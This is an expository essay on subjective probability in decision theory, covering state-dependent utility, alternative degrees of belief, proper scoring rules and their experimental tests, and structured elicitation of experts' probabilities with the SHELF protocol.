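The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler have tried several ways to recover a single probability. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, they use how a person's preferences among acts change when the person receives new information about which states are likely. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, they stay within Savage's framework, accept that many probability measures fit the same preferences, and offer an economic reason for selecting one.

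A later note, also titled *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, adds a second set of preferences, over imaginary lotteries that specify the chance of each state together with the prize. The person's rankings of these lotteries and of ordinary acts must agree within any one state.

The case of the downhearted husband shows how this helps. In his ordinary bets, he is indifferent between $50 if his wife survives and $100 if she dies. He may think survival twice as likely as death, or a dollar may be worth twice as much to him if she survives. To find out which, we ask him to imagine a lottery that gives her exactly an even chance of survival, and he is still indifferent between the two bets. Since the chances are equal in the lottery, a dollar must be worth twice as much to him if she survives. This fully explains his ordinary bets, so his own probability that she survives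 must be one half.

If he had really thought that she would survive with probability 0.8, he would have given the same answer about the imaginary lottery, but he would have accepted only $12.50 on her survival in place of $100 on her death. The two answers together identify his belief.

Whether the extra questions yield a unique probability depends on how they fix the chances. In *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, Karni and Philippe Mongin find that an earlier system by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind does not guarantee a unique probability, because it depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. Karni and Schmeidler's own system does guarantee one. The probability it gives can differ from the standard theory's even for somebody whose preferences appear state-independent, as it should for the downhearted husband.

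Nobody can offer the husband a lottery that sets his wife's chance of survival, so he has to report what he would prefer. Baccelli argues that every complete solution must similarly rely on more than choices. This is a serious problem for economists who want to infer beliefs from behaviour alone. It matters less to the husband, who can ask himself what he would prefer, although he may be mistaken about how he would feel.

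### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

The philosopher Lyle Zynda kept the utilities fixed and changed the decision rule. In an example from 2000, Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, replaces the probability p with a function b, where

b(E) = 9p(E) + 1.

If the walker gives rain a probability of 0.3, then b is 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for dry weather. An impossible event has a b of 1 and a certain event has a b of 10. The values for rain and dry weather add up to 11 rather than 10, so b does not obey the laws of probability even if we divide it by 10 to give a certain event the value 1.

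Someone whose degrees of belief were given by b could choose by a different rule. For each event on which an act has a single consequence, they would multiply b by the utility of the consequence, subtract the utility once, and add up the results. For the umbrella decision, this gives:

- carry: (3.7 × 6 − 6) + (7.3 × 8 − 8) = 66.6
- leave: (3.7 × 0 − 0) + (7.3 × 10 − 10) = 63.0

These are nine times the expected utilities of 7.4 and 7.0. The rule always gives nine times the expected utility because (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, so a person who follows it ranks all acts as an expected-utility maximiser does.

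Zynda's example challenges a common argument that rational degrees of belief must be probabilities. According to the argument, a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms, and anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as having probabilities, so a rational person's degrees of belief are probabilities. But the same person can also be represented as having the degrees of belief given by b. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to treat p, rather than b, as describing what the person believes.

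One reply is that p and b describe the same beliefs on different scales, as 30°C and 86°F describe the same temperature. The philosopher Alan Hájek rejected this because, by definition, a function whose values do not add as probabilities must is not a probability function. Elliott answers in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that this does not settle the matter, because a person's confidence is not itself a number and several kinds of number may represent it accurately.

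Elliott would even accept a scale on which the values of events are combined by multiplying. If c(E) = 10 to the power p(E), the walker's values are about 2 for rain and 5 for dry weather, and their product is 10, the value for an event that is certain. To evaluate an act, she raises each value to the power of the corresponding utility and multiplies the results. Carrying the umbrella gets 10 to the power 7.4 and leaving it gets 10 to the power 7.0, so she again carries it.

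He draws the line at representations that divide the work differently between belief and something else. For example, suppose that a third walker has a confidence of only 0.09 in rain and 0.49 in dry weather, the squares of the first walker's probabilities. She is also optimistic about risk. To value an act, she starts with the utility of the worse consequence and adds the possible gain, multiplied by the square root of her confidence that she will get it:

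- carry: 6 + √0.49 × (8 − 6) = 7.4
- leave: 0 + √0.49 × (10 − 0) = 7.0

She also makes all the same choices as someone with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but Elliott counts her psychology as different. The second walker, with her state-dependent utilities, differs even more, because she thinks rain is far more likely than dry weather but bets as if they were equally likely.

This distinction seems right. Someone who infers from her choices that rain has a probability of 0.3 should worry that this number might combine her confidence with optimism, or with how much she cares about rainy days, but not that the probability might "really" be 3.7.

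### Belief without preference

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that these theorems can serve neither of the main purposes for which philosophers have used them. One is to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. The other is to justify the rules that people should have probabilistic degrees of belief and maximise expected utility.

The problem with the first use is that any definition based on the theorem seems either inaccurate or uninteresting. If we define a person's degrees of belief as the numbers Savage's theorem supplies, anyone who violates the postulates has none, and real people often violate them. We could simply stipulate that "degree of belief" refers to these numbers, but we would learn nothing from that about people's opinions.

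The second use then fails as well. If only people who already maximise expected utility have probabilities, the advice to maximise it applies only to people who don't need it. The theorem does not show that the numbers describe a state of mind, but it may still show that the postulates and expected utility must be accepted or rejected together, which is enough for Savage to use the postulates as a test of consistency.

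Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) describes a Zen monk who has beliefs but is indifferent between all outcomes. He may think rain more likely than snow, but he would not care which of the two he bet on. His indifference violates P5 (something matters) and is compatible with any beliefs. Baccelli's devastated husband is in the same position for a single event, his wife's death, because he has no preferences about what happens to him if she dies.

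The monk is a problem for the view that having a probability consists in having certain preferences. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, calls this view constructivism and attributes it to Savage. On the rival view, realism, preferences are evidence of a belief that exists independently of them. A realist can say that the monk has probabilities that nobody can measure by offering him bets. The monk may still know that he expects rain.

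### Adding a ranking of confidence

A realist can also build confidence into the theorem from the start. In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott uses two rankings. One ranks acts by preference, and the other ranks events by how confident the person is that they will happen. Savage defined the second ranking in terms of the first, so that a person counts as more confident of whichever event they would rather bet on. Elliott treats this match between confidence and betting as a condition that a person might not meet.

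The first walker meets this condition, since she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and is indifferent between betting on them. The second does not, because she is more confident of rain but is still indifferent between the bets. A theorem that includes the condition does not apply to her, so it does not assign her a false probability.

People can use the same condition to check what their own choices imply. If someone feels sure that one event is more likely than another but would rather bet on the other, either the stakes are distorting her choice or she is wrong about her confidence. She may miss a discrepancy if she compares only two events. Suppose her probability of dry weather is 0.8, but she cares slightly less about what happens on dry days, so her bets imply 0.7. If she compares dry weather only with rain, she finds no discrepancy, because she is more confident of dry weather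 and prefers to bet on it. She would find one if she compared dry weather with drawing one of 750 winning numbers out of 1,000, because she would be more confident of dry weather but would rather bet on the numbers.

Elliott's theory still needs preferences, because a confidence ranking may not be rich enough to determine numerical probabilities. If the only uncertainty is whether it will rain, being more confident of dry weather is consistent with every probability of dry weather above one half. Elliott's theorem therefore finds the utilities first and then the probabilities, as Ramsey did. For example, if the walker is indifferent between 3 extra units of utility in dry weather and 7 in the rain, dry weather must be 7/3 times as probable as rain, so its probability is 0.7.

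This approach depends on evidence about a person's confidence that does not come from bets, such as her own reports of how sure she is. Savage distrusted such reports, and an observer may have good reason to distrust them too, but a person examining her own opinions can hardly avoid using them.

### Probabilities without expected utility

Expected utility, the other half of Savage's description, is easier to drop. In choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

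These people don't seem confused about the probabilities. In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992), Mark Machina and David Schmeidler set out to separate a person's beliefs from their attitude to risk without assuming expected utility. They drop P2 and strengthen P4, so that which of two events a person would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize or on what they would get if neither event happened. A person who satisfies their axioms is probabilistically sophisticated, which means that they have a single probability measure and care about an act only through the probabilities it gives to the consequences. They may still weigh those probabilities by some rule other than expected utility.

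Someone with Allais's preferences can be probabilistically sophisticated, and can then work out their probabilities from their choices between simple bets. This method fails for the woman who would rather bet on either side of a fair coin than on either party, because no single probability measure fits her choices.

In *Eliciting Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals*, Liebrich and Wang (2026) study the same idea in finance. They try to recover the probabilities behind the values that a bank assigns to uncertain losses. One common measure, Expected Shortfall, is the average loss in a chosen fraction of cases, such as the worst 10%. If a flood has a probability of 0.02, the Expected Shortfall at 10% of losing one dollar if there is a flood is 0.02/0.10 = 0.20. A regulator who knows the fraction can multiply this value by 0.10 to recover the probability.

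Another measure, Value-at-Risk, reveals much less. At the corresponding level, it assigns this bet a loss of zero if the flood's probability is 0.10 or less, and one dollar if it is more. Liebrich and Wang's general method does not work for Value-at-Risk, so they develop a modified one. They describe their results as purely theoretical, but the example also applies to individuals. A person who responds to a risk only when its probability passes some threshold cannot learn from that response how likely they think it is.

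Neth weakens the rationality assumptions further, to include people who make outright mistakes. In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, most subjects preferred the second of these lotteries:

- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

The first lottery gives at least as good a chance as the second of reaching any given amount, and a better chance of reaching some amounts. Preferring the second violates stochastic dominance, which even Machina and Schmeidler's axioms require. This preference doesn't show that the subjects had no probabilities.

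Neth's theorem therefore places conditions only on preferences between bets with two outcomes, one better than the other. The person must be able to rank bets on different events for the same prize, and must obey P2 and P4 for these bets. They must also like getting a prize for sure at least as much as having a chance of it, and like having a chance of it at least as much as going without. If we also assume that events are finely divisible, Savage's counting argument still works and yields a unique probability. The person need not be able to compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star.

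This lets an adviser tell somebody something new. Suppose that Ann would rather win a dollar if a marble drawn from an urn is red than if it is black. She is then offered two bets that both pay $2 if the marble is yellow. The first also pays $1 if it is red, and the second also pays $1 if it is black. She may be undecided, or may even prefer the second. But her original preference shows that she thinks red more likely than black, so an adviser can tell her to take the first bet. This is a good answer to the complaint that decision theory can advise only people who already follow it.

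The theorem does not apply to someone who cannot rank the simple bets. A person may have some idea of how likely life on Mars is and how likely rain is tomorrow, but be unable to compare the two. Neth sets such people aside because the aim is to explain how people with some irrational preferences can have precise probabilities. State-dependent utility also remains a problem. The downhearted husband satisfies all of Neth's conditions, but his preferences among simple bets imply that his wife will survive with probability 2/3, while he believes that her chances are even.

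## Can payments get people to report their probabilities truthfully?

Even if a prize is worth the same to a person whether or not the event happens, unlike money to the downhearted husband, the person may have a reason to misstate a probability. A weather forecaster whose probability of rain is 0.7 might announce 0.9, because listeners complain more about getting soaked than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. Economists and statisticians have devised payments under which she does best to announce 0.7. These payments work only if she already has a probability and somebody can check later whether it rained.

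### A bet against a known chance

An experimenter can offer the forecaster a choice between winning $100 if it rains and winning $100 with a known chance, for example by drawing from numbered tickets. Her matching probability is the known chance that makes the two options equally attractive to her. If she cares only about her chance of winning, her matching probability equals her probability of rain, 0.7. The halving search is also a way to find a matching probability, but it requires a long list of questions fixed in advance to keep people honest.

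In a shorter version, the forecaster reports only one number, r. The experimenter then draws a number q at random between 0 and 1. If q is above r, the forecaster gets the $100 with probability q. Otherwise, she gets the $100 only if it rains.

Suppose she reports 0.5. The understatement matters only if q falls between 0.5 and 0.7. She then gets a chance of, say, 0.6, when she would rather have bet on rain. If she reports 0.9, the overstatement matters only if q falls between 0.7 and 0.9, and she then has to bet on rain when she could have had a chance of, say, 0.8. Whatever q turns out to be, she can't do better than by reporting 0.7. If every q is equally likely and her probability of rain is p, her overall chance of winning is

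p × r + (1 − r²)/2.

With p = 0.7, this is 0.745 for a truthful report and 0.725 for a report of 0.5.

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak introduced the random draw in 1964 as a way to elicit prices. In their version, the forecaster owns a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and names the lowest price at which she would sell it. The experimenter draws a price at random, and she sells at that price if it is higher than hers. Her number determines only whether she sells, not what she receives, so she lacks the seller's usual reason to ask for too much. But her honest price still depends on her utility for money.

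Drawing a chance instead of a price removes this problem, because she then compares two ways of winning the same prize. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) traces this version to a 1973 paper by Ducharme and Donnell. The economist Edi Karni analysed it formally in 2009, and *Explaining the BDM* (Healy, 2018) says the idea comes directly from Savage's 1954 book.

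Karni also described a version with a clock, in which the chance on offer rises from zero until the person stops or it reaches the number the experimenter has drawn. *Belief Elicitation in the Presence of Naïve Respondents* (Hao and Houser, 2012) compared the two versions in a laboratory and found that the clock gave more accurate results when enough participants were naive about the incentives. More people followed the best strategy under the clock, and the clock often stopped before a naive participant had given an answer.

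### Proper scoring rules

The forecaster can also receive a score that depends on her report and the weather, with no lottery at all. Suppose she reports r and loses (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry. With a probability of 0.7 for rain, her expected loss is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = r² − 1.4r + 0.7 = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The square is never negative and is zero only at r = 0.7, so her expected loss is lowest when she reports her true probability. For any probability p, the expected loss is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), and her report r affects only the first term. This scoring rule is called the quadratic rule, or the Brier score after the meteorological statistician who published it in 1950.

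A scoring rule is proper if a person who maximises expected score does best by reporting truthfully. Some natural rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster whose probability of rain is 0.7 reports a probability r, and receives r dollars if it rains and 1 − r dollars if it stays dry. Her expected payment is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, so she does best to report 1 instead of 0.7.

The logarithmic rule is proper, and charges her −ln(r) if it rains and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. With three or more possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper rule in which the score depends only on the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. But if she reports 0 for something that then happens, her loss is infinite. Savage thought this was a reason to forbid reports below about one in a thousand when using the rule, rather than to reject it.

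Savage described all the proper rules in an article published in December 1971, a month after his death. Suppose a rule pays Y(r) if the event happens and Z(r) if it does not. Someone with probability p who reports r expects to receive

p × Y(r) + (1 − p) × Z(r).

For a fixed report, the expected payment is a straight line when plotted against p. Let J(p) be the expected payment for reporting p truthfully. As Schlag and colleagues state Savage's result, truthful reporting is the only best choice exactly when J is strictly convex (its graph curves upwards throughout) and the line for each report r touches the graph at p = r. A line that touches such a curve at one point lies below it everywhere else, so someone whose probability is not r expects less from reporting r than from telling the truth.

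The same result shows how to construct a proper rule from an upward-curving graph. For a report of r, the rule uses the tangent to the graph at r. It pays the tangent's height at p = 1 if the event happens and its height at p = 0 if it does not. For example, take J(p) = 1 − p + p². At 0.7 the curve has a height of 0.79 and a slope of 0.4, so a report of 0.7 pays 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not. For any report r, the two payments are 1 − (1 − r)² and 1 − r², which is the quadratic rule with one added to every score.

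Savage also showed that every proper rule is equivalent to a share in some business, real or imaginary. Suppose the walker asks a friend for the probability of rain, acts on the answer, and pays the friend in proportion to how well things turn out for her. The friend has no reason to lie, because a false report can't lead to a better decision. The walker's best expected utility is the larger of 8 − 2p and 10 − 10p, and its graph is two straight lines that meet at p = 0.25. She carries the umbrella whenever the reported probability is above 0.25, so the friend would do equally well by reporting 0.3 or 0.9. Savage called such a rule only weakly proper. To make the friend reveal an exact probability, the payments have to depend on differences between reports even when those differences don't affect the walker's decision.

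### Savage's practical difficulties

Savage ended his 1971 article with a long section on what might go wrong in practice. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, quotes most of it and considers it typical of Savage to test his own mathematics this way.

One difficulty is that the report can affect whether anyone learns the answer. If a geologist tells an oil company that a site is probably dry, the company does not drill, and nobody finds out whether she was right. Similarly, nobody learns how a patient would have fared in an operation that did not take place. Savage suggested giving the geologist a small share of the company's profits and losses, provided the company would use her probabilities in its decisions. This gives her a reason to be honest even about wells that the company never drills. But she may also want to look worthy of promotion, which could give her a reason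 to misreport her probabilities.

Payments also give people little reason to report very small probabilities accurately. Under the quadratic rule with $100 at stake, someone whose probability is one in a million loses only about a hundredth of a cent, on average, by reporting one in a thousand. Savage considered asking about many cases at once. Nobody could usefully bet with him on whether the newly married Smiths' first birth would be quadruplets, but he could say that he expected about two sets in the next million American births. But a real expert would take into account that Mrs Smith was very young and a twin herself, and there would not be enough similar mothers to count.

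Savage found it surprisingly hard to say which proper rule is best, because an ideal person would give the same answer under all of them. But real people put more effort into some answers than others. For example, if hardly any money depends on whether a game ends in a tie, they have little reason to think carefully about ties. Savage also doubted that untrained people would understand a rule stated in squares or logarithms, so he recommended tables or a device like a slide rule.

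He nevertheless hoped that schools would use proper rules to score multiple-choice tests, so that students learned to distinguish being fairly sure from being certain. This could fail if only the best score won a prize, because students would then try to maximise their chance of coming first and might report more extreme probabilities than they held.

People might also use scoring rules on themselves. Savage wrote that "it is by no means easy to elicit your own probabilities", and he named vagueness as a major obstacle. People who had experimented on themselves generally felt that practice with the rules helped them overcome it. Savage thought this promising, though hard to test and even to state precisely.

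Savage was also concerned about the size of the payments. Larger payments encourage a person to think harder, but they also make the report more likely to reflect the person's utility for money as well as their probability. He hoped that small or purely symbolic payments would be enough.

### How risk aversion changes the best report

The quadratic rule is proper only for someone whose utility is proportional to money over the range of the payments. Suppose the forecaster receives 100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) dollars if it rains and 100 × (1 − r²) dollars if it does not, and her utility for x dollars is √x. With a probability of 0.7 for rain, three possible reports compare as follows:

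| Report | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | $91.00 | $51.00 | $79.00 | 8.820 |
| 0.65 | $87.75 | $57.75 | $78.75 | 8.837 |
| 0.50 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | 8.660 |

Her best report is about 0.65. By moving towards 0.5, she gives up 25 cents on average but brings the two payments closer together. Someone more averse to risk would move further, and a report of 0.5 removes all the risk.

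Smaller payments would not help her if her utility depends only on the payment. Dividing every payment by 100 divides every utility by 10, so her best report would still be 0.65. Schlag and colleagues cite Armantier and Treich's proof that smaller payments reduce the distortion only if a person's relative risk aversion rises with the amount at stake. In Armantier and Treich's experiment, subjects distorted their reports less when the payments were low, which suggests that relative risk aversion usually does rise with the amount at stake.

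If the experimenter knows a person's utility function, he can adjust the payments in advance. For example, if her utility is the square root of the payment, he can pay her the square of the quadratic score, so that her utility equals the score. Otherwise, he can try to correct her reports afterwards. Offerman and colleagues asked people to report the known chances of various results with two ten-sided dice, then used each person's errors to correct their reports about other events. But many people reported 0.5 for a whole range of chances, so the experimenters could not tell from a report of 0.5 which chance a person had in mind.

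Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, extend Savage's result to people with exponential utility. Such a person's utility for a payment s is −exp(−θs), where θ measures how strongly they dislike risk. The person wants the expected value of exp(−θs) to be as small as possible. Liu and Saona prove that a rule is proper for a person with a known θ exactly when the values of exp(−θs), rather than the payments themselves, are the heights of tangents to a curve. The curve must be positive and bend downwards, since the person is minimising. For instance, if θ is 1, an experimenter could pay

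ln 2 − ln(1 + (1 − r)²) if it rains, and ln 2 − ln(1 + r²) if it does not.

The forecaster's expected value of exp(−s) is then one half plus half her expected quadratic loss, so it is lowest at r = 0.7.

Money payments achieve much less when θ is unknown. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, Liu and Saona find only two kinds of rule that are proper for every θ. The first kind makes payments that do not depend on the report. The second pays the forecaster a fixed higher amount if the outcome she reported as more likely occurs, and a fixed lower amount otherwise. An experimenter could therefore learn whether she thinks rain is more likely than not, but not whether her probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

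Liu and Saona also consider how to pay a person to do costly research before reporting. When there are two outcomes and the payments have fixed limits, one of the best rules offers one fixed pair of payments for every report above the person's prior and another for every report below it. If the forecaster's prior is 0.5, this rule gives her the strongest possible incentive to study the weather, but no reason to distinguish 0.6 from 0.9 when she reports.

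### Paying in chances of a prize

The forecaster's attitude to risk stops mattering if her reward is a chance of winning a single prize instead of an amount of money. Schlag and colleagues trace this idea to a 1961 paper by Smith, who said he had adapted it from Savage's 1954 book, although Savage credited Smith with it. The economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui applied it to the quadratic rule in 2013 and called the result the binarized scoring rule.

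Under this rule, the forecaster wins a fixed prize with chance 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it does not. Her overall chance of winning is

0.7(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.3(1 − r²) = 0.79 − (r − 0.7)².

She wants this chance to be as high as possible whatever her utility function, including √x, because she can only win the prize or not. The rule also works for people who violate expected utility, as long as they prefer a higher overall chance of winning. It does not work for the downhearted husband, because the prize is worth half as much to him if his wife dies.

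An experimenter can apply the rule without mentioning squares by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins if it rains and her report r is above the smaller number, or if it stays dry and r is below the larger one. Both numbers exceed r with probability (1 − r)², so if it rains she wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)².

Under the random-chance method, if q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, reporting r instead of the true probability p lowers the overall chance of winning by (r − p)²/2, half as much as under the binarized rule.

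Early tests were encouraging. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) found evidence that people rewarded with chances of winning a prize under the quadratic rule reported as if their utility were linear. The binarized rule soon became a standard choice in economics experiments.

### Telling people the answer and asking for it back

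In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule by asking people for probabilities that they had just been told. In each of ten rounds, undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, and learned the chance that the experimenters would select the red one, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 per cent. They then reported how likely they thought red was, for a chance of winning $8.

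The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report would give them the best chance of the prize. What differed was how much else people learned about the incentives. One group of 60 also saw on the screen, as they moved a slider, the chance of winning that each report would give them with either urn. A second group of 60 saw no such numbers. A third group, of 59, saw the numbers and had a calculator that combined them into an overall chance of winning. Danz and colleagues later added a group of 60 who got a short description of the method with the two random numbers. The percentages of reports that differed from the stated chance were:

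| Information about the incentives | All chances | Stated chance of 50% | Other stated chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full numbers | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| Full numbers and a calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 |
| Description without numbers | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 |
| Only the advice to be accurate | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 |

People who could see exactly how the rule rewarded honesty reported less honestly than people who were not given the numbers. Their false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average. When the true chance was not 50 per cent, 54 per cent of their false reports lay between the true chance and 50 per cent, and 33 per cent lay between the true chance and the nearer extreme. The group without the numbers did not show this pull towards the centre.

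The chances of winning may explain this. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the urn is red. Someone who reports 0.8 has a 96 per cent chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36 per cent chance if it is blue. Reporting 0.7 changes these to 91 and 51 per cent. Losing five points if the urn is red to gain fifteen if it is blue looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely, or who wants some protection against the bad outcome. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84 to 83 per cent, a difference worth eight cents. Risk aversion did not predict who misreported, which is what one would expect if the rule had removed its influence.

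In another group of 60, people began without the numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. They made false reports 21.7 per cent of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2 per cent in the last two. Danz and colleagues also had 162 people choose between pairs of lottery tickets with the same chances as under the rule, without asking them for a probability. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the chance that the red ticket would count was 20 per cent, about half chose a pair in which the two tickets' chances of winning were closer to equal.

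The binarized rule therefore worked best when people took the experimenters' word for it. All 60 people who were not shown the numbers could ask for the payment details at the end, but only one did. Danz and colleagues find it jarring to depend on incentives that people do not understand, since the purpose of paying people is to give them a reason to be truthful. In a later online experiment, false reports also rose under an ordinary quadratic rule, from 25.6 per cent when people did not see the numbers to 39.2 per cent when they did.

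Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. This makes a statistical mistake less likely but does not show whether other people would behave the same way.

A new experiment at the Technical University in Freiberg, Germany, could have helped settle this. In *Replication*, Lehmann (2025) planned to ask 140 people at a conference to predict results of the UK National Lottery, according to the experiment's registry entry. Players of the lottery choose six of 59 numbers, so anyone can calculate the true chances. Half of the participants would see the numerical incentives. The experiment ran in October 2025, but only eight people took part, far too few to test the effect. The entry lists no results.

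Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson have since reviewed experimental tests of many such methods and conclude that the most popular ones fail these tests. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and the random-chance method with asking people without paying for accuracy. Both payment methods required considerably more mental effort. Older studies that Danz and colleagues cite found that payment improved reports, but it is doubtful whether the extra complexity is worthwhile in every setting.

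### When the payment changes the choice

Experimenters often want to know how confident people are in something they have just done, such as answering a question. Paying people for accurate confidence reports can give them a reason to answer badly. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) discuss a student who must answer a multiple-choice question and then report the probability that the answer is right.

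Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 0.4, B and C 0.3 each, and D zero. A correct answer earns $1. Reporting a probability r that the chosen answer is right earns $2 times the quadratic score, which is 1 − (1 − r)² if the answer is right and 1 − r² if it is wrong. If the student chooses A and reports 0.4, the expected payment is $1.92, with $0.40 from the answer and $1.52 from the report. If the student chooses D and reports zero, the report alone earns $2.00. The report is truthful in both cases, but a student who wants to maximize their expected payment will choose an answer they know is wrong.

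The random-chance method avoids this problem because a student who reports truthfully wins with probability (1 + p²)/2, which rises with the probability p that the answer is right. The student therefore does best to choose A for both payments. The quadratic score is highest when p is near 0 or 1, so a student who is certain of being wrong can expect to score as well as one who is certain of being right.

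Pęski and Stewart work out which questions an experimenter can pay people to answer without distorting their original choice. The experimenter can always ask what payoff people expect from their choice, which for one multiple-choice question is equivalent to asking how likely their answer is to be right. For a test with several questions, the experimenter can ask how much better people expect to do in the second half than in the first, but not how likely they are to score above some fixed mark. For suitable questions, the experimenter can honestly advise people to choose as well as they can and then report what they believe. This is useful because such advice worked better in the urn experiments than a full explanation of the payments.

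### Beliefs with no answer to check against

In the urn experiments, Danz and colleagues could count a report of 0.7 as false because they had told the person the probability was 0.8. Nobody can check the forecaster's report this way. If she reports 0.65 and it rains, she may have believed 0.65, or she may have believed 0.7 and lowered her report. Schlag and colleagues point out that the true belief is usually unobservable, so researchers have to use indirect checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1 or whether a person's other choices fit the report. Someone who always reports a number halfway between her belief and one half passes the first check. If she believes 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, she reports 0.6 and 0.4, which still add up to 1.

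Giving people the answer also makes the task unusually easy. They can copy the stated chance without forming any opinion, which may explain some of the accuracy of the group without numbers. In later stages of the same rounds, people saw balls drawn from the selected urn and had to revise their probabilities themselves. Few calculated the correct probability. But when the correct probability was not close to one half or certainty, those who could see the incentives reported exactly one half 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.9 per cent for those who could not.

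Danz and colleagues found a similar effect on beliefs that people formed themselves. They repeated a study by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund in which people did sums in groups of four and chose between payment for each correct answer and a tournament that only the best performer could win. People then reported how likely they were to have come first. Among the 74 who did not see the numerical incentives, men rated their chances about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among the 68 who saw them, the gap was about 4 points and not statistically significant. A researcher with only the second set of reports would have concluded that differences in confidence did not help explain why more men entered the tournament.

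The comparison shows that the payment information changed the reports, but it can't show what any one person believed. The reports from the group without this information agreed with the earlier study, which is some reason to trust them more.

Danz and colleagues question whether people hold exact probabilities at all. If they do not, a more refined payment will produce a precise number without making their opinions more precise. The researchers suggest asking simpler questions, such as which outcome is most likely or whether a probability is above a particular threshold, and offering larger rewards for correct answers. In the vaccine decision, for example, where the threshold was 0.05, the official could let an adviser choose between a prize if the virus spreads and a 1 in 20 chance of the same prize.

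## How are probabilities drawn from experts, and how can the answers be checked?

The vaccine will come too late for this winter even if the official approves it today, so hospitals need to know how many babies they might admit with the virus and how uncertain that number is. Paying an adviser for accuracy gives the adviser a reason to be honest, but doesn't help the adviser work out what to say. Analysts help with that by using structured interviews called elicitation protocols.

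### One expert's answer

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software for running such interviews. A facilitator who understands elicitation leads a small group of subject experts.

Elicitation starts with defining the quantity precisely enough that somebody could later check it. For example, experts might be asked "How many babies under one will the country's hospitals admit with the virus between October and March?", which has a definite answer, instead of "How bad will the virus be?", which is too vague.

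The experts then review the evidence. NICE DSU's *TSD 26*, British guidance on estimating how long patients will survive, adapts SHELF and includes a dossier of evidence, training in probability judgements and a practice exercise. The dossier matters because people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. O'Hagan (2019) points out in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that for experts this tends to be recent evidence and evidence they helped produce.

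Next, each expert answers privately. Suppose Clara, an epidemiologist, first gives the lowest and highest numbers of admissions she finds plausible. She then gives her median, 300, the number she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. To find her lower quartile, she supposes the figure is below 300 and divides that range into two equally probable parts, at 250. In the same way, she puts her upper quartile at 350. She should now be equally happy to stake a prize on any of four ranges: below 250, 250 to 300, 300 to 350, and above 350.

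The facilitator finds that a normal distribution fits these three numbers exactly. Its quartiles are 0.674 standard deviations from its mean, so the standard deviation is 50/0.674, or about 74. The facilitator then shows Clara what the distribution implies, including a 9% chance that admissions will exceed 400, the most the hospitals can handle.

Clara objects that admissions passed 400 in three of the last ten winters, and says the chance is more like 30%. But she has already said that there is only a 25% chance of more than 350. No curve can fit both answers, so she has to change at least one. She realises that she was thinking mainly of the last few winters, which were mild, and revises her numbers:

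| | First answers | Revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 250 | 250 |
| Median | 300 | 320 |
| Upper quartile | 350 | 410 |
| Fitted curve | Normal | Log-normal |
| Implied 90% range | 178 to 422 | 175 to 585 |
| Implied chance of more than 400 | 9% | 27% |

The log-normal curve has a longer tail on the right, which fits her new answers. She looks at the 27% and accepts it in place of her 30%. The hospitals' chance of running out of beds has tripled.

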